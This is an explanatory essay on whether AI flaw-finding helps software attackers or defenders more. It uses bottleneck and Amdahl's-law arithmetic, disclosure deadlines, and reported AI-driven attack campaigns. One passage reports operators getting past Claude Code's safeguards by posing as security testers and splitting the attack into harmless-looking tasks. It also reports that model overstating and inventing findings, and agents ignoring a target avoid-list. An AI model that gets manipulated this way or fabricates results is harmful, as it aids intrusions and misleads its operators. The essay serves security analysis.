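# Which side's bottleneck a dual-use AI capability relieves

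## What does a dual-use capability score measure, and what is a bottleneck?

A dual-use capability is a skill of an AI model that can be used both to cause harm and to protect against it. One example is finding software flaws. Almost every program contains mistakes in its code that let an outsider crash the machine, read its data or take control of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the skill that lets an attacker discover these flaws quickly also lets a defender find and patch them first.

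Developers test how well models find flaws and publish the results. A high score does not show that attackers and defenders will benefit equally, as many readers infer, because the two groups have different jobs to do. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the improvements that made it better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. They do not claim that both sides will benefit equally, and they expect the advantage to go to whichever side gets the most out of the tools. Bengio and colleagues call the effect on the balance between attack and defence uncertain. To judge how much each side gains, one has to know what a score counts and what each side still has to do once the model has done its part.

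### Scores

A capability score is a model's result on a test of a skill. Most such tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that every model receives in the same form. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the organisers chose real programs and planted flaws in them, and one AI system found 77% of the planted flaws without human help.

A test's name is a poor guide to the skill it measures. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) covers about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, meaning working code or methods that abuse a flaw. CyberGym, for instance, gives the model a description of one of 1,507 known flaws, and the model must produce an input that crashes the program but not its corrected version. The model does not have to find the flaw. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws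 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how far the model gets through 16 steps towards running code of its own choice. In June 2026 Epoch AI could name only one benchmark explicitly about defence, in which the model reads threat reports and writes rules for detecting the threats. It knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the leading models still had room to improve.

Carlini and colleagues reached the same limit. Mythos Preview had nearly maxed out their benchmarks, so they had it search real software for unreported flaws. This removes the concern that the model is recalling answers from its training data, but the result is still a count of flaws.

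Scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model will look better than it is if it saw the test questions in training, and worse if testers fail to draw out its full ability. Good results on tests where the model can read a program's source code do not carry over reliably to settings where an attacker cannot see the code. One system finished in the top 3% of a 2025 contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Most evaluations also test isolated skills and leave out the rest of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a security team that hears of a high score in reverse engineering (working out from a finished program how it functions) still does not know which protection to buy or which procedure to change.

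### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person or group achieves with the AI than without it, measured on the final outcome. A defender's final outcome is fewer machines that an intruder can enter, and a criminal's is money or data.

Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares the definitions. RAND, a research institute, counts any gain in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Security Institute ties uplift studies to the harm that bad actors could do with AI. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it to mean the change from one model version to the next. Under OpenAI's usage, a higher score is itself uplift, so the inference from scores to uplift for attackers or defenders becomes true by definition.

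A benchmark tests only the AI working alone, so it can't measure uplift on people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools such as search engines, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The uplift is the difference between the results of people with the AI and people without it. The results of the AI alone show whether the people contributed anything or only passed on its output. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends several well-defined measurements of success at key points along a procedure instead of a single figure, which would show at which step the AI helped.

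Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. The distinction also applies to defenders. A small firm that can check its own code for the first time gains capability, while a large security team that checks ten times as much code as last year gains throughput.

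### One flaw, two sequences of steps

In a hypothetical but typical case, a software library that decodes video files has a flaw that makes it write data outside its own memory when it processes a malformed file. Browsers, phones and televisions all include the library.

The defender's standard steps are discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment, according to *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of flaws. A researcher finds the flaw in the video library and reports it to the maintainers, who may be a company or a handful of volunteers. The maintainers then triage it, which means checking that the flaw is real, judging how serious it is and deciding what to fix first. Some triage can happen before the report goes out. Carlini and colleagues had a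 fresh copy of the model re-examine each finding, and professional testers then checked the most severe ones by hand.

If the flaw is real, the maintainers write and test corrected code, called the patch, and release it. The phones and television sets are still open to attack, because their makers first have to build the new version of the library into their own products. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". Each owner then has to install the update, which is deployment. The time between release and installation is the patch gap in the usual sense. Willis considers the flaw fixed for users only when they have installed the update. In CERT/CC's division of the work, the vendor prepares the patch and only the deployer installs it. CERT/CC also notes that steps can recur, since each organisation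 that receives a report may have to validate it again. In this example, that could mean a separate check at every phone maker.

An attacker can start by discovering a flaw, as the researcher does, or by comparing the code before and after a published patch to work out what the mistake was. Either way, the attacker then needs an exploit, and building one is a separate skill. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, was good at finding flaws, but Carlini and colleagues report that it turned the ones it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same test.

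To benefit from an exploit, an attacker has to choose targets that run the library, get the malformed file to them and past their other protections, and keep access long enough to collect a ransom or steal documents, for example. Security professionals often describe this attack chain with a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which Rodriguez and colleagues adopt. Its seven stages are reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation of software that keeps the access open, command and control of that software from a distance, and actions on objectives. Putting reconnaissance first suits an attacker who starts with a victim and looks for a way in, whereas an attacker who starts with a new exploit looks for machines it works on. Some attack chains need no software flaw. Rodriguez and colleagues include phishing, for example, in which attackers trick a person into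 giving them access.

Discovery is a step in both the attacker's and the defender's sequence, and the same search of the same code serves either side. Demonstrating that a flaw can be abused also partly serves both, since it gives an attacker the beginning of an exploit and gives maintainers evidence that the report is not a false alarm. Epoch AI partly credits Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms to its skill at exploits. How close such a demonstration comes to a weapon is debatable. Google Project Zero wrote in its disclosure policy FAQ (2019, last updated July 2025) that the demonstration code it publishes almost always needs substantial further work before it is useful in an attack.

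From there, the defender depends on maintainers to accept the report, manufacturers to adopt the patch, and owners to install it. The attacker needs a way into particular machines and has to use it without being noticed. The two sequences overlap again when the patch is released, because anyone, including the attacker, can read it.

### Zero-days, n-days and the 90 days

A zero-day is a flaw with no patch available. An n-day is a publicly known flaw that remains unpatched on some machines. The flaw in the video library is a zero-day until the maintainers release the patch, then an n-day for as long as some owners have not installed it. Carlini and colleagues use "zero-day" more narrowly, for an undiscovered flaw. Their definition excludes the weeks when the maintainers know about the flaw and are still working on the patch, even though a phone's owner still has nothing to install.

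The danger of an n-day depends on how quickly attackers get from the patch to an exploit. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports Anthropic's own research, in which its model Mythos Preview did work in hours that used to take weeks. Project Zero's *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) takes a similar view, treating a delay of zero between patch and exploit as a reasonable, if imperfect, model of how attackers behave.

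The finder of a zero-day flaw usually tells only the software's maker for 90 days, then publishes the details even if no patch exists. Before Google Project Zero adopted deadlines, its researchers had let makers set the date for more than a decade; many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Under the team's rules until November 2026, a maker who patched in time got a further 30 days before publication so that users could install the update. A maker who was nearly ready could get 14 days' grace, and a flaw already under attack had a seven-day deadline. By July 2025 the team had set the 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them without a patch, so makers met the terms in 95.5% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how many users installed the patches.

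The convention rests on the assumptions that fixes move at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, as Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains. Anthropic thinks neither still holds. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise, with room to negotiate over software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure. Project Zero has kept its 90-day period for now but dropped the extra 30 days. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

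In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns against the shorter periods, saying maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Software makers told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could lead them to fix the flaws it reports before more serious ones from other sources. Silvanovich cites such concerns as the reason for shortening the period in stages.

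### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the step or resource that limits final output, so relieving it raises output while relieving the others does not. Suppose a bakery has a mixer that can prepare dough for 100 loaves an hour and an oven that can bake 60, and customers buy every loaf. With a mixer twice as fast, the bakery still sells 60 loaves an hour, and unbaked dough piles up. A second oven of the same size raises sales to 100 loaves an hour rather than 120, because the mixer is now the bottleneck. The unbaked dough corresponds to what security teams call a backlog, the known flaws that await triage, a patch or its deployment.

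Rodriguez and colleagues use "bottleneck" a little differently, to mean any stage of an attack that presents the attacker with significant hurdles and so gives the defender a better chance to interfere. They looked for such stages in records of real breaches, and asked experts to estimate how much time, effort and knowledge each stage of past attacks had taken. They concede that these estimates are subjective and vary with the context. By their definition, one attack can contain several bottlenecks, and a hard stage can count as one even if it does not limit the number of attacks that succeed. If the bakers kneaded by hand, kneading might be their most tiring job, but extra kneaders would not increase sales while the oven was full.

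Under the stricter definition, finding flaws is the attackers' bottleneck if their finding more flaws, with everything else unchanged, would lead to more successful break-ins. It is the defenders' bottleneck if their finding more, under the same condition, would leave fewer machines open to attack.

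## Why can the same skill help one side more than the other?

Attackers and defenders have different work left after they find a flaw, so a model that finds flaws faster can help one side more than the other. Two calculations explain the difference, one of how much a group completes in a month and one of how long a single job takes.

### Output per month

When every item must go through every step, output equals the capacity of the slowest step. In the bakery, that was first the oven and then the mixer.

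Three hypothetical groups start using a model that makes them ten times as fast at finding flaws and helps with nothing else. Before using it, an attacker finds 2 usable flaws a month and can build 4 exploits and run 20 intrusions. A company that defends its own network finds 50 flaws a month, can triage 40 and can deploy fixes for 20. A software maker finds 25 flaws a month in its own product and can fix 300.

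| Invented group | Monthly capacity at each step | Output before | Output with tenfold discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | find 2, build 4, intrude 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Defender | find 50, triage 40, fix and deploy 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Software maker | find 25, fix 300 | 25 | 250 |

The attacker now finds 20 flaws but can build only 4 exploits, so break-ins double. The defender finds 500 flaws and still closes 20, and its backlog of untriaged reports grows by 460 a month instead of 10. The software maker had spare capacity for fixing, so it gets the full tenfold gain. A model twenty times as fast would bring it only a twelvefold gain, because the company can fix at most 300 flaws.

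The software maker is also on the defending side, and it gains the most. The advantage therefore goes to whoever has spare capacity in the steps after the one the model speeds up, whether they are attacking or defending.

The attacker's result also depends on the assumption that each intrusion uses up one exploit. If one exploit served ten intrusions, the original 2 exploits would already fill the attacker's capacity of 20 intrusions, and finding more flaws would not lead to more. The defender's gain also can't be subtracted from the attacker's, because the first is measured in repairs and the second in intrusions.

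*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attack and defence as a race in which the slower of finding and patching limits the defender, so improving only the faster one may help little. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) reaches the same rule with its own model, and describes security work changing from being limited by search to being limited by the capacity to fix.

### Time per job

Sometimes what counts is how soon one job is finished, for instance whether a patch reaches a machine before the attacker does. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. The same reasoning applies to any job whose steps follow one another. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the rest still takes 1 − p of the original time and the faster part takes p/s. The whole job becomes faster by a factor of

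1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an attacker needs 100 days for a campaign and spends 60 of them finding a flaw and building the exploit. A model that does this part ten times as fast cuts it to 6 days, so the campaign takes 46 days and is 2.17 times as fast. A defender also needs 100 days, from the start of the search to the last patched machine, but spends only 10 of them searching. The same model cuts the defender's total to 91 days, which is 1.10 times as fast. Even if the model took no time at all, the attacker would be only 2.5 times as fast and the defender 1.11 times. These shares are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on them.

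For some defenders, writing fixes faster would leave most of the patching time unchanged. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 471 days for hospital systems to deploy a fix. If writing the fix took another 30 days, a model that wrote it instantly would shorten the total wait by 6%.

Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that an attack campaign stays slow if any part of it stays slow. Many parts, such as scanning directories or encrypting a disk, are already so fast that AI can hardly speed them up, and attackers sometimes work slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can also add delays that AI can't shorten, for example by requiring a person to approve the deletion of important files.

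Amdahl's law also implies that speeding up the last slow step brings the largest gain. A model that does 90% of a job a hundred times as fast makes the whole job about nine times as fast. If it does the remaining 10% at that speed too, the whole job becomes a hundred times as fast. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, therefore expects the largest effect on attacks when AI takes over the hardest remaining steps. At the time, Withers called a system that could carry out an entire attack by itself speculative. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reports a later test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network without active defenders in 3 of 10 attempts.

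Amdahl's law does not account for time spent waiting in a queue. Under the formula, the hypothetical defender at least finishes each job a little sooner. But if 500 reports arrive in a month and the team can triage only 40 a month, clearing the remaining 460 takes eleven and a half months, even if no more arrive. Faster discovery can then make a serious flaw wait longer for attention. The formula also assumes that the steps never overlap. Lohn points out that attackers can sometimes carry out stages in parallel, and that some stages recur.

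### When one step can make up for another

The slowest-step rule is strict. It assumes that plenty at one step can't make up for a shortage at another. In practice it often can, to a degree. A company can move engineers from searching to writing patches, and a report that comes with a working demonstration takes less time to triage. Economists describe such partial substitution with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

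Y = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the output, each x is the capacity of a step, and each a is that step's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The number ρ, which can't exceed 1, measures how easily the steps can replace one another. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, Y approaches the smallest x, which is the slowest-step rule. As ρ approaches 0, a tenfold increase at one step multiplies output by 10^a, however little capacity the other steps have. At ρ = 1 the steps replace one another perfectly, and Y is the weighted average of the x values.

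Applied to the three invented groups, with equal weights for each group's steps, the function gives the following gains from tenfold discovery.

| Invented group | No substitution | Some substitution (ρ = −1) | Easy substitution (ρ near 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 2.0 times | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |
| Defender | no gain | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |
| Software maker | 10 times | 5.9 times | 3.2 times |

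The attacker still gains far more than the defender if extra work on one step can partly make up for a shortage of work on another, but the two gain equally if it can do so easily. The argument for unequal gains therefore depends on the steps being poor substitutes for one another. That is plausible where different organisations carry out the steps, since the researcher who finds the flaw in the video library can't install the patch on anybody's television. It is less plausible inside a software company that employs both the people who search for flaws and the people who fix them.

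Attackers can also choose between whole routes of attack. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, list known flaws, stolen credentials, exposed systems, deception of staff, insiders and suppliers as routes that can be cheaper than developing a new exploit. They therefore doubt that cheaper discovery translates directly into stronger attackers. Suppose the invented attacker also makes 15 intrusions a month with stolen passwords. A tenfold increase in discovery then raises the total from 17 to 19, a gain of 12% instead of the 100% in the first calculation. Having several routes also makes attackers harder to stop, because closing one route may only send them to another.

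### A model that speeds up several steps

So far the model has only found flaws. Pesoli and colleagues argue that current systems also make it easier to understand unfamiliar code, produce test cases, demonstrate a flaw's impact, write the report and draft the patch. If a model speeds up every step equally, each group works faster by the same factor and the asymmetry disappears.

If the model speeds up only some steps, the result depends on which ones. Suppose it also makes the invented attacker ten times as fast at building exploits. The attacker can now find 20 flaws, build 40 exploits and run 20 intrusions, so its output rises from 2 to 20. The improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview on the Firefox test suggests that discovery and exploit-building can improve together. If the model makes the defender's triage ten times as fast, the defender still closes only 20 flaws, because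 it can't deploy more fixes. Doubling its capacity to fix and deploy would raise that to 40, even without better discovery.

Pesoli and colleagues calculate the defender's average cost per genuine flaw, including the costs of generating reports, validating them, preparing fixes and having maintainers triage and review the work. A cheaper AI model reduces only the cost of generating reports. If a person needs two hours to check each report, checking takes four hours per genuine flaw when half the reports are genuine, and twenty when only one in ten is. A model that finds many more candidates but raises more false alarms can therefore increase the cost of a fix, while one that supplies good evidence with each report reduces the checking time.

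### One well-chosen fix

Counting fixes gives every flaw equal weight. Mosk argues on economic grounds that a flaw is worth finding only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. So the defender in the example might gain from finding ten times as many flaws, even though it still fixes 20 a month, provided it chooses better ones to fix.

Suppose attackers would use one in fifty of the flaws the defender finds. Then there is one dangerous flaw among the original 50 and ten among 500. If the team picks 40 reports at random for triage, it can expect to see 0.8 dangerous flaws in either case, so the extra reports don't help. If the model can rank the reports reliably before anyone reads them, all ten dangerous flaws reach the team, which has the capacity to fix them. The benefit comes from the ranking, which a test that only counts discovered flaws doesn't measure.

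A single fix can also stop an attack that depends on several flaws in a row. Lohn lists the attacker's need to get through every layer of defence among the defender's traditional advantages. The attacker's corresponding advantage is needing only one success. In Lohn's example, a strong defensive system finds and closes a million weaknesses, while a weak offensive system finds a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in. If both systems drew at random from a pool of two million weaknesses, about 500 of the attacker's thousand would still be open.

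The result changes if the stronger system finds every flaw that the weaker one finds, because the attacker then has no flaws left to exploit unless its system is just as capable. Withers regards this as an open empirical question, and says that a country with the best systems risks less by sharing its tools if stronger systems reliably find whatever weaker ones do. Guo and colleagues mention the opposite hypothesis, that randomness in the models' output leads the two sides to find different flaws, so defenders spend their effort on flaws that attackers never use.

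### The case that attackers gain more

The most direct case comes from Guo and colleagues, who surveyed uses of AI at each step of attack and defence and concluded that attackers would gain more in the short term. Their survey found no work on using AI to deploy fixes. Deploying a fix requires testing it, resolving conflicts with other software, rolling it out and checking it afterwards, and some old systems never receive one. In the meantime, attackers can exploit the known vulnerability (an n-day). Of the reasons Guo and colleagues give, slow deployment comes closest to the slowest-step rule.

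A failure can hurt the defender more than the attacker. An attacker whose AI-written exploit fails can try again or move to another target. A defender whose automatic patch is wrong may shut down its own business, so people have to check the patches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same concern about sectors where reliability is essential, since no standard methods exist for assuring the quality of AI tools there. In terms of Amdahl's law, the same model gives the defender a smaller speedup, s, on the task it accelerates, because human checking uses up some of the time the model saves.

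They also argue that nearly every defensive skill has an offensive use. Software that generates patches and tests can also help generate exploits, and an agent that installs patches automatically could install malicious programs. This shows that the skills are dual-use, but showing that attackers gain more from them requires the arguments about cost and deployment.

Some of the evidence is old. Guo and colleagues worked with models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, when AI had little role in triage or patching. This weakens their judgement of what models can do more than their argument about deployment, because much of the delay in deployment comes from testing and scheduling. Lohn agrees that writing patches has rarely been the main difficulty for defenders and that installing them takes much longer. He adds that bureaucracy can be the bottleneck, for example when a government must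 approve the purchase of a tool before its staff may use it. Faster technology then helps attackers more, because they wait for fewer approvals.

Withers thinks AI has helped defenders on balance until now, because it lets them watch large networks and respond at machine speed. He gives three reasons why this could reverse. AI could automate entire attacks, defenders tolerate unreliable systems less than attackers do, and the best models are expensive to run. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, but with a model that performs better the longer it runs, the cost rises with every program it examines. If a thorough search cost $1,000 per program, an attacker could search ten of a company's thousand programs for $10,000, but the company would need $1 million to search them all, so money would be its bottleneck. Withers notes that the price of a given level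 of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, but the newest models stay expensive, and an attacker may be using those.

### The case that defenders gain more in the end

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine traditional arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and considered how AI might change each. He found "no single answer". He reasons that defenders' slow steps, usually seen as a weakness, may give them more room to improve than attackers, who already act fast when an opportunity comes up. This is especially true of getting protections installed widely. Slow steps remain a handicap only if AI can't speed them up. CSET's summary gives two conditions for a defensive advantage: AI must reliably do the hardening work that now overwhelms defenders, and defenders must keep pace with the discovery of new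 flaws. Defenders could then use their power to impose delays and gain more than attackers do.

An experiment also favours defenders, though in a restricted setting. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked live opponents and protected their own systems, with points for keeping services running. Attacks that needed several stages often failed to finish within the 15 minutes allowed. Defensive agents often found and blocked the dangerous inputs sooner, though this sometimes disrupted the service. These defenders could change their own systems directly, without waiting for manufacturers to adopt a patch or for millions of owners to install it. The paper calls for tests that add such delays. The result fits the slowest-step rule, which predicts that defenders will do better when they can avoid the delays that usually hold them back most.

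According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects that AI could eventually benefit security overall if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as their adversaries do. The paper also points to poorly funded organisations with old systems, which face attackers strengthened by AI but can't absorb AI defences. These organisations could be worse off even if defenders gain on average.

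Guo and colleagues also expect the balance to shift towards defenders in the long term, because developers can give defenders early access to new models, AI can come to write and verify patches, and repeated searching and fixing makes the remaining flaws harder to find. Withers thinks defenders have the advantage now but attackers may gain it later. Much of the disagreement is about whether the supply of flaws can run low. Guo and colleagues' forecast requires that it can, since otherwise each round of fixing would leave attackers as much to find as before. Withers thinks that complex software, as developers now build it, contains an effectively inexhaustible number of flaws. Lohn doubts that the number is infinite but notes that the rate at which people have found flaws is consistent with an infinite supply.

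All three suggest building software with fewer flaws from the start. Defenders would then have fewer flaws to triage and fewer patches to write and deploy, so their slow steps would matter less. Programming languages that prevent memory errors, such as the one in the video library, help. Mathematically proving that a program meets its specification goes further, but it has required a great deal of labour. Guo and colleagues note that the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took engineers tens of person-years. They also report early work in which AI writes parts of such proofs.

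## What limits attackers?

Before capable AI, attackers had more vulnerable targets than they could exploit. Murphy and Stone (2025) conclude in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that human labour and the difficulty of writing exploits limited the number of attacks. They cite 2017 research that found specialists took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and fell behind the field after about three years. Well-paid jobs in the software industry drew away many people who could have done this work for criminals. The ransomware group Conti advertised jobs that required considerable training, which suggests it could have attacked more organisations with more staff.

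Attackers also need a way into a particular network, enough attention to work through each target, and a way to turn access into money or intelligence. Murphy and Stone start from a simple economic model in which attackers go ahead only if they expect to earn more than the attack costs them. Hours of skilled work and the risk of arrest both add to the cost. A company with poor security could go unharmed for years because nobody thought it worth the hours. AI that saves those hours changes the calculation, though not equally for an intelligence service, a criminal group and a beginner.

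### State groups

State groups can employ exploit developers, and they seldom need to make money from an attack or worry about arrest at home. They are probably limited by the time of skilled operators, who must study each target, find a way in and sort what they steal. Outsiders can't check this directly, because intelligence services don't publish their staffing.

The clearest evidence that AI can save this time comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, using its programming agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they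 split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved key steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in or choosing which data to take. In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving permission. Even at ten minutes per review, one person could approve 48 break-ins in an eight-hour day.

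Anthropic nevertheless confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among the 30 or so targets. Its own intervention may explain part of this, since it spent ten days investigating the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. The model also hindered the attackers by overstating its findings and sometimes making them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. The operators had to spend time checking its claims, as maintainers do when they triage bad reports. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

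Anthropic could observe only the use of its own model, and it has a commercial interest in that model's reputation. A critic quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* (2025) accepts that such tools probably lower labour costs but denies that they fundamentally change cyberattacks. These claims are compatible, because if skilled labour was what limited the group, cheaper labour lets it attack more targets with familiar methods. The operators in this campaign relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available tools.

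Newer models can do more of the work inside a network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, estimates that the attack takes human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In a later AISI test, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved state of the model) completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger April version, which probably explains the two different scores on "The Last Ones".

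The simulation omits much of what would stop a real intruder. The network is small and weakly defended, and the model starts with access to it. The network has no defenders on duty and no defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone has given it access and told it to attack. The test doesn't cover choosing a worthwhile target or using what the intruder finds there.

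The model kept getting further as AISI let it process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (short pieces of text), and AISI expects a higher limit to bring more progress. A wealthy state that can't train operators quickly enough may therefore be able to buy computing instead.

### Organised criminals

Criminals need their attacks to be profitable, so the hours they spend on each victim matter more to them than to a state. A campaign in August and September 2026 gives an idea of what happens when they can spend less time on each victim.

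The target was PaperCut, software that schools, companies and other organisations use to manage printing. On 27 August its maker released emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Together, the flaws let an outsider run commands on a PaperCut server without a password. On 31 August someone, probably a Russian speaker, started using AI agents to develop an exploit. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. GreyNoise (2026), a security company that uses decoy machines to watch attackers, reconstructed what followed.

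The attacker started with an empty folder, downloaded the security notice and the versions of PaperCut from before and after the patch, and compared them. Some agents developed and tested exploits while others compiled lists of possible targets. The attacker also built a small practice network. Just under four hours after starting, the attacker ran commands on the server of a real victim in Australia. A little over two hours later, the attacker had domain administrator rights there, which give control over all the organisation's Windows computers.

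The next morning the attacker set hundreds of agents to work on the full list. They broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of 1 September they had entered more than 223 PaperCut systems, and by the following afternoon they had entered the rest. GreyNoise told SC Media (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, 2026) that it had noticed only a handful of human interruptions and that the agents did the great majority of tasks on their own.

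GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised PaperCut installations and could name 395 of the organisations affected. Its tables by country and by industry each add up to 440, so they count installations, even though the column heading is "Victims". The industry table lists 15 installations whose owners GreyNoise could not identify. That leaves 425 for the 395 named organisations, so some must have had more than one. SC Media's figure of 204 victim organisations in education is therefore a count of installations. GreyNoise found victims in 48 countries, counting Puerto Rico separately.

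| How far the attacker got | Installations | Share of the 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Collected login credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Collected secrets of the operating system or domain | 147 | 33% |
| Controlled the organisation's whole Windows network | 12 | 3% |

The attacker did not need AI to find the flaws, because others had already found them and the maker had announced them. AI relieved the bottlenecks that came next. It built a working exploit in hours, although the published patch made this easier than the work behind the three-week average from 2017. It also gave each target more attention than a small group of people could have given.

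The security company Blackpoint found the attacker's files on a server the attacker had left open to the internet. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* (2026) describes a list of 517 targets from 1 September and a file from the same day that sorts 291 failures by cause. That leaves 226 targets, close to the number of systems GreyNoise counts for that day. The attacker's software could work on 200 targets at once and retry the failures up to 100 times, with a different remedy for each kind. Blackpoint concludes that the AI's main contribution was to save human effort, and that the exploitation technique was not new.

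The attacker rarely gained control of a whole network. When it did, the step took between 5 and 144 minutes, though the attacker had left some of these victims alone for days first. GreyNoise attributes those delays to the attacker's inaction. It is less clear why the other organisations escaped, at least until GreyNoise stopped observing. Some successful routes relied on weaknesses that better-maintained networks would not have had, such as a pair of 2021 flaws that the victim had never patched. A Cloudflare firewall stopped at least one attempt at the start. But the attacker may also not have got round to the rest, in which case a model that found more flaws would have added to the attacker's backlog of unfinished break-ins.

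Another intruder's behaviour fits this explanation. GreyNoise's *99 IPs but a C2 ain’t one* (2026) describes attacks on servers that manage Check Point firewalls. There were at least 22 victims, and the confirmed activity ran from 17 October to 2 November 2026. The intruder spent days working inside one victim's network. They sent the other 21 a bulk command, which failed on every server, and GreyNoise saw no second attempt. GreyNoise believes AI did much of the scanning, exploitation and tool-building, but it also saw a person typing commands. It doesn't know who the intruder was or what they wanted.

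Large numbers of agents are also hard to supervise. The PaperCut attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa. According to GreyNoise's country table, 20 of the 440 installations were in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa. GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents didn't follow the list. An attacker who avoids a country because its police could reach them would have to check the agents' targets more closely, which would use up some of the time the agents saved.

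### From access to money

In 2012 Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that thieves had enough stolen bank passwords but were limited later in the attack by a shortage of "mules", people who accept the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Thieves needed mules because banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer. If mules are scarce, stealing more passwords brings in no more money.

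That reasoning doesn't apply well to ransomware. Victims send ransoms directly, usually in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse the payment. The criminals still have to find victims who can pay, negotiate with them and launder the proceeds, but they don't need a mule for every stolen account. Murphy and Stone take Conti's vacancies as a sign that a shortage of staff, rather than of paying victims, limited the group. They also cite Herley's 2012 work on how attackers choose targets that are likely to bring in money. The older finding about mules may well still hold for theft from bank accounts. For extortion, labour is the more plausible limit, but job advertisements are weak evidence for it.

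The evidence from the PaperCut campaign is inconclusive. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to pass the access on or use it for data theft or ransomware. Earlier break-ins through PaperCut had led to extortion. Blackpoint's analysis shows that the attacker wanted footholds to return to, and *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit* (2026) describes how the attacker had packaged victims' systems for reuse. When the researchers copied the files, 45 of these packages had a working connection into the victim's network. Someone selling access for others to profit from would prepare it this way, but so would an attacker who planned to come back later.

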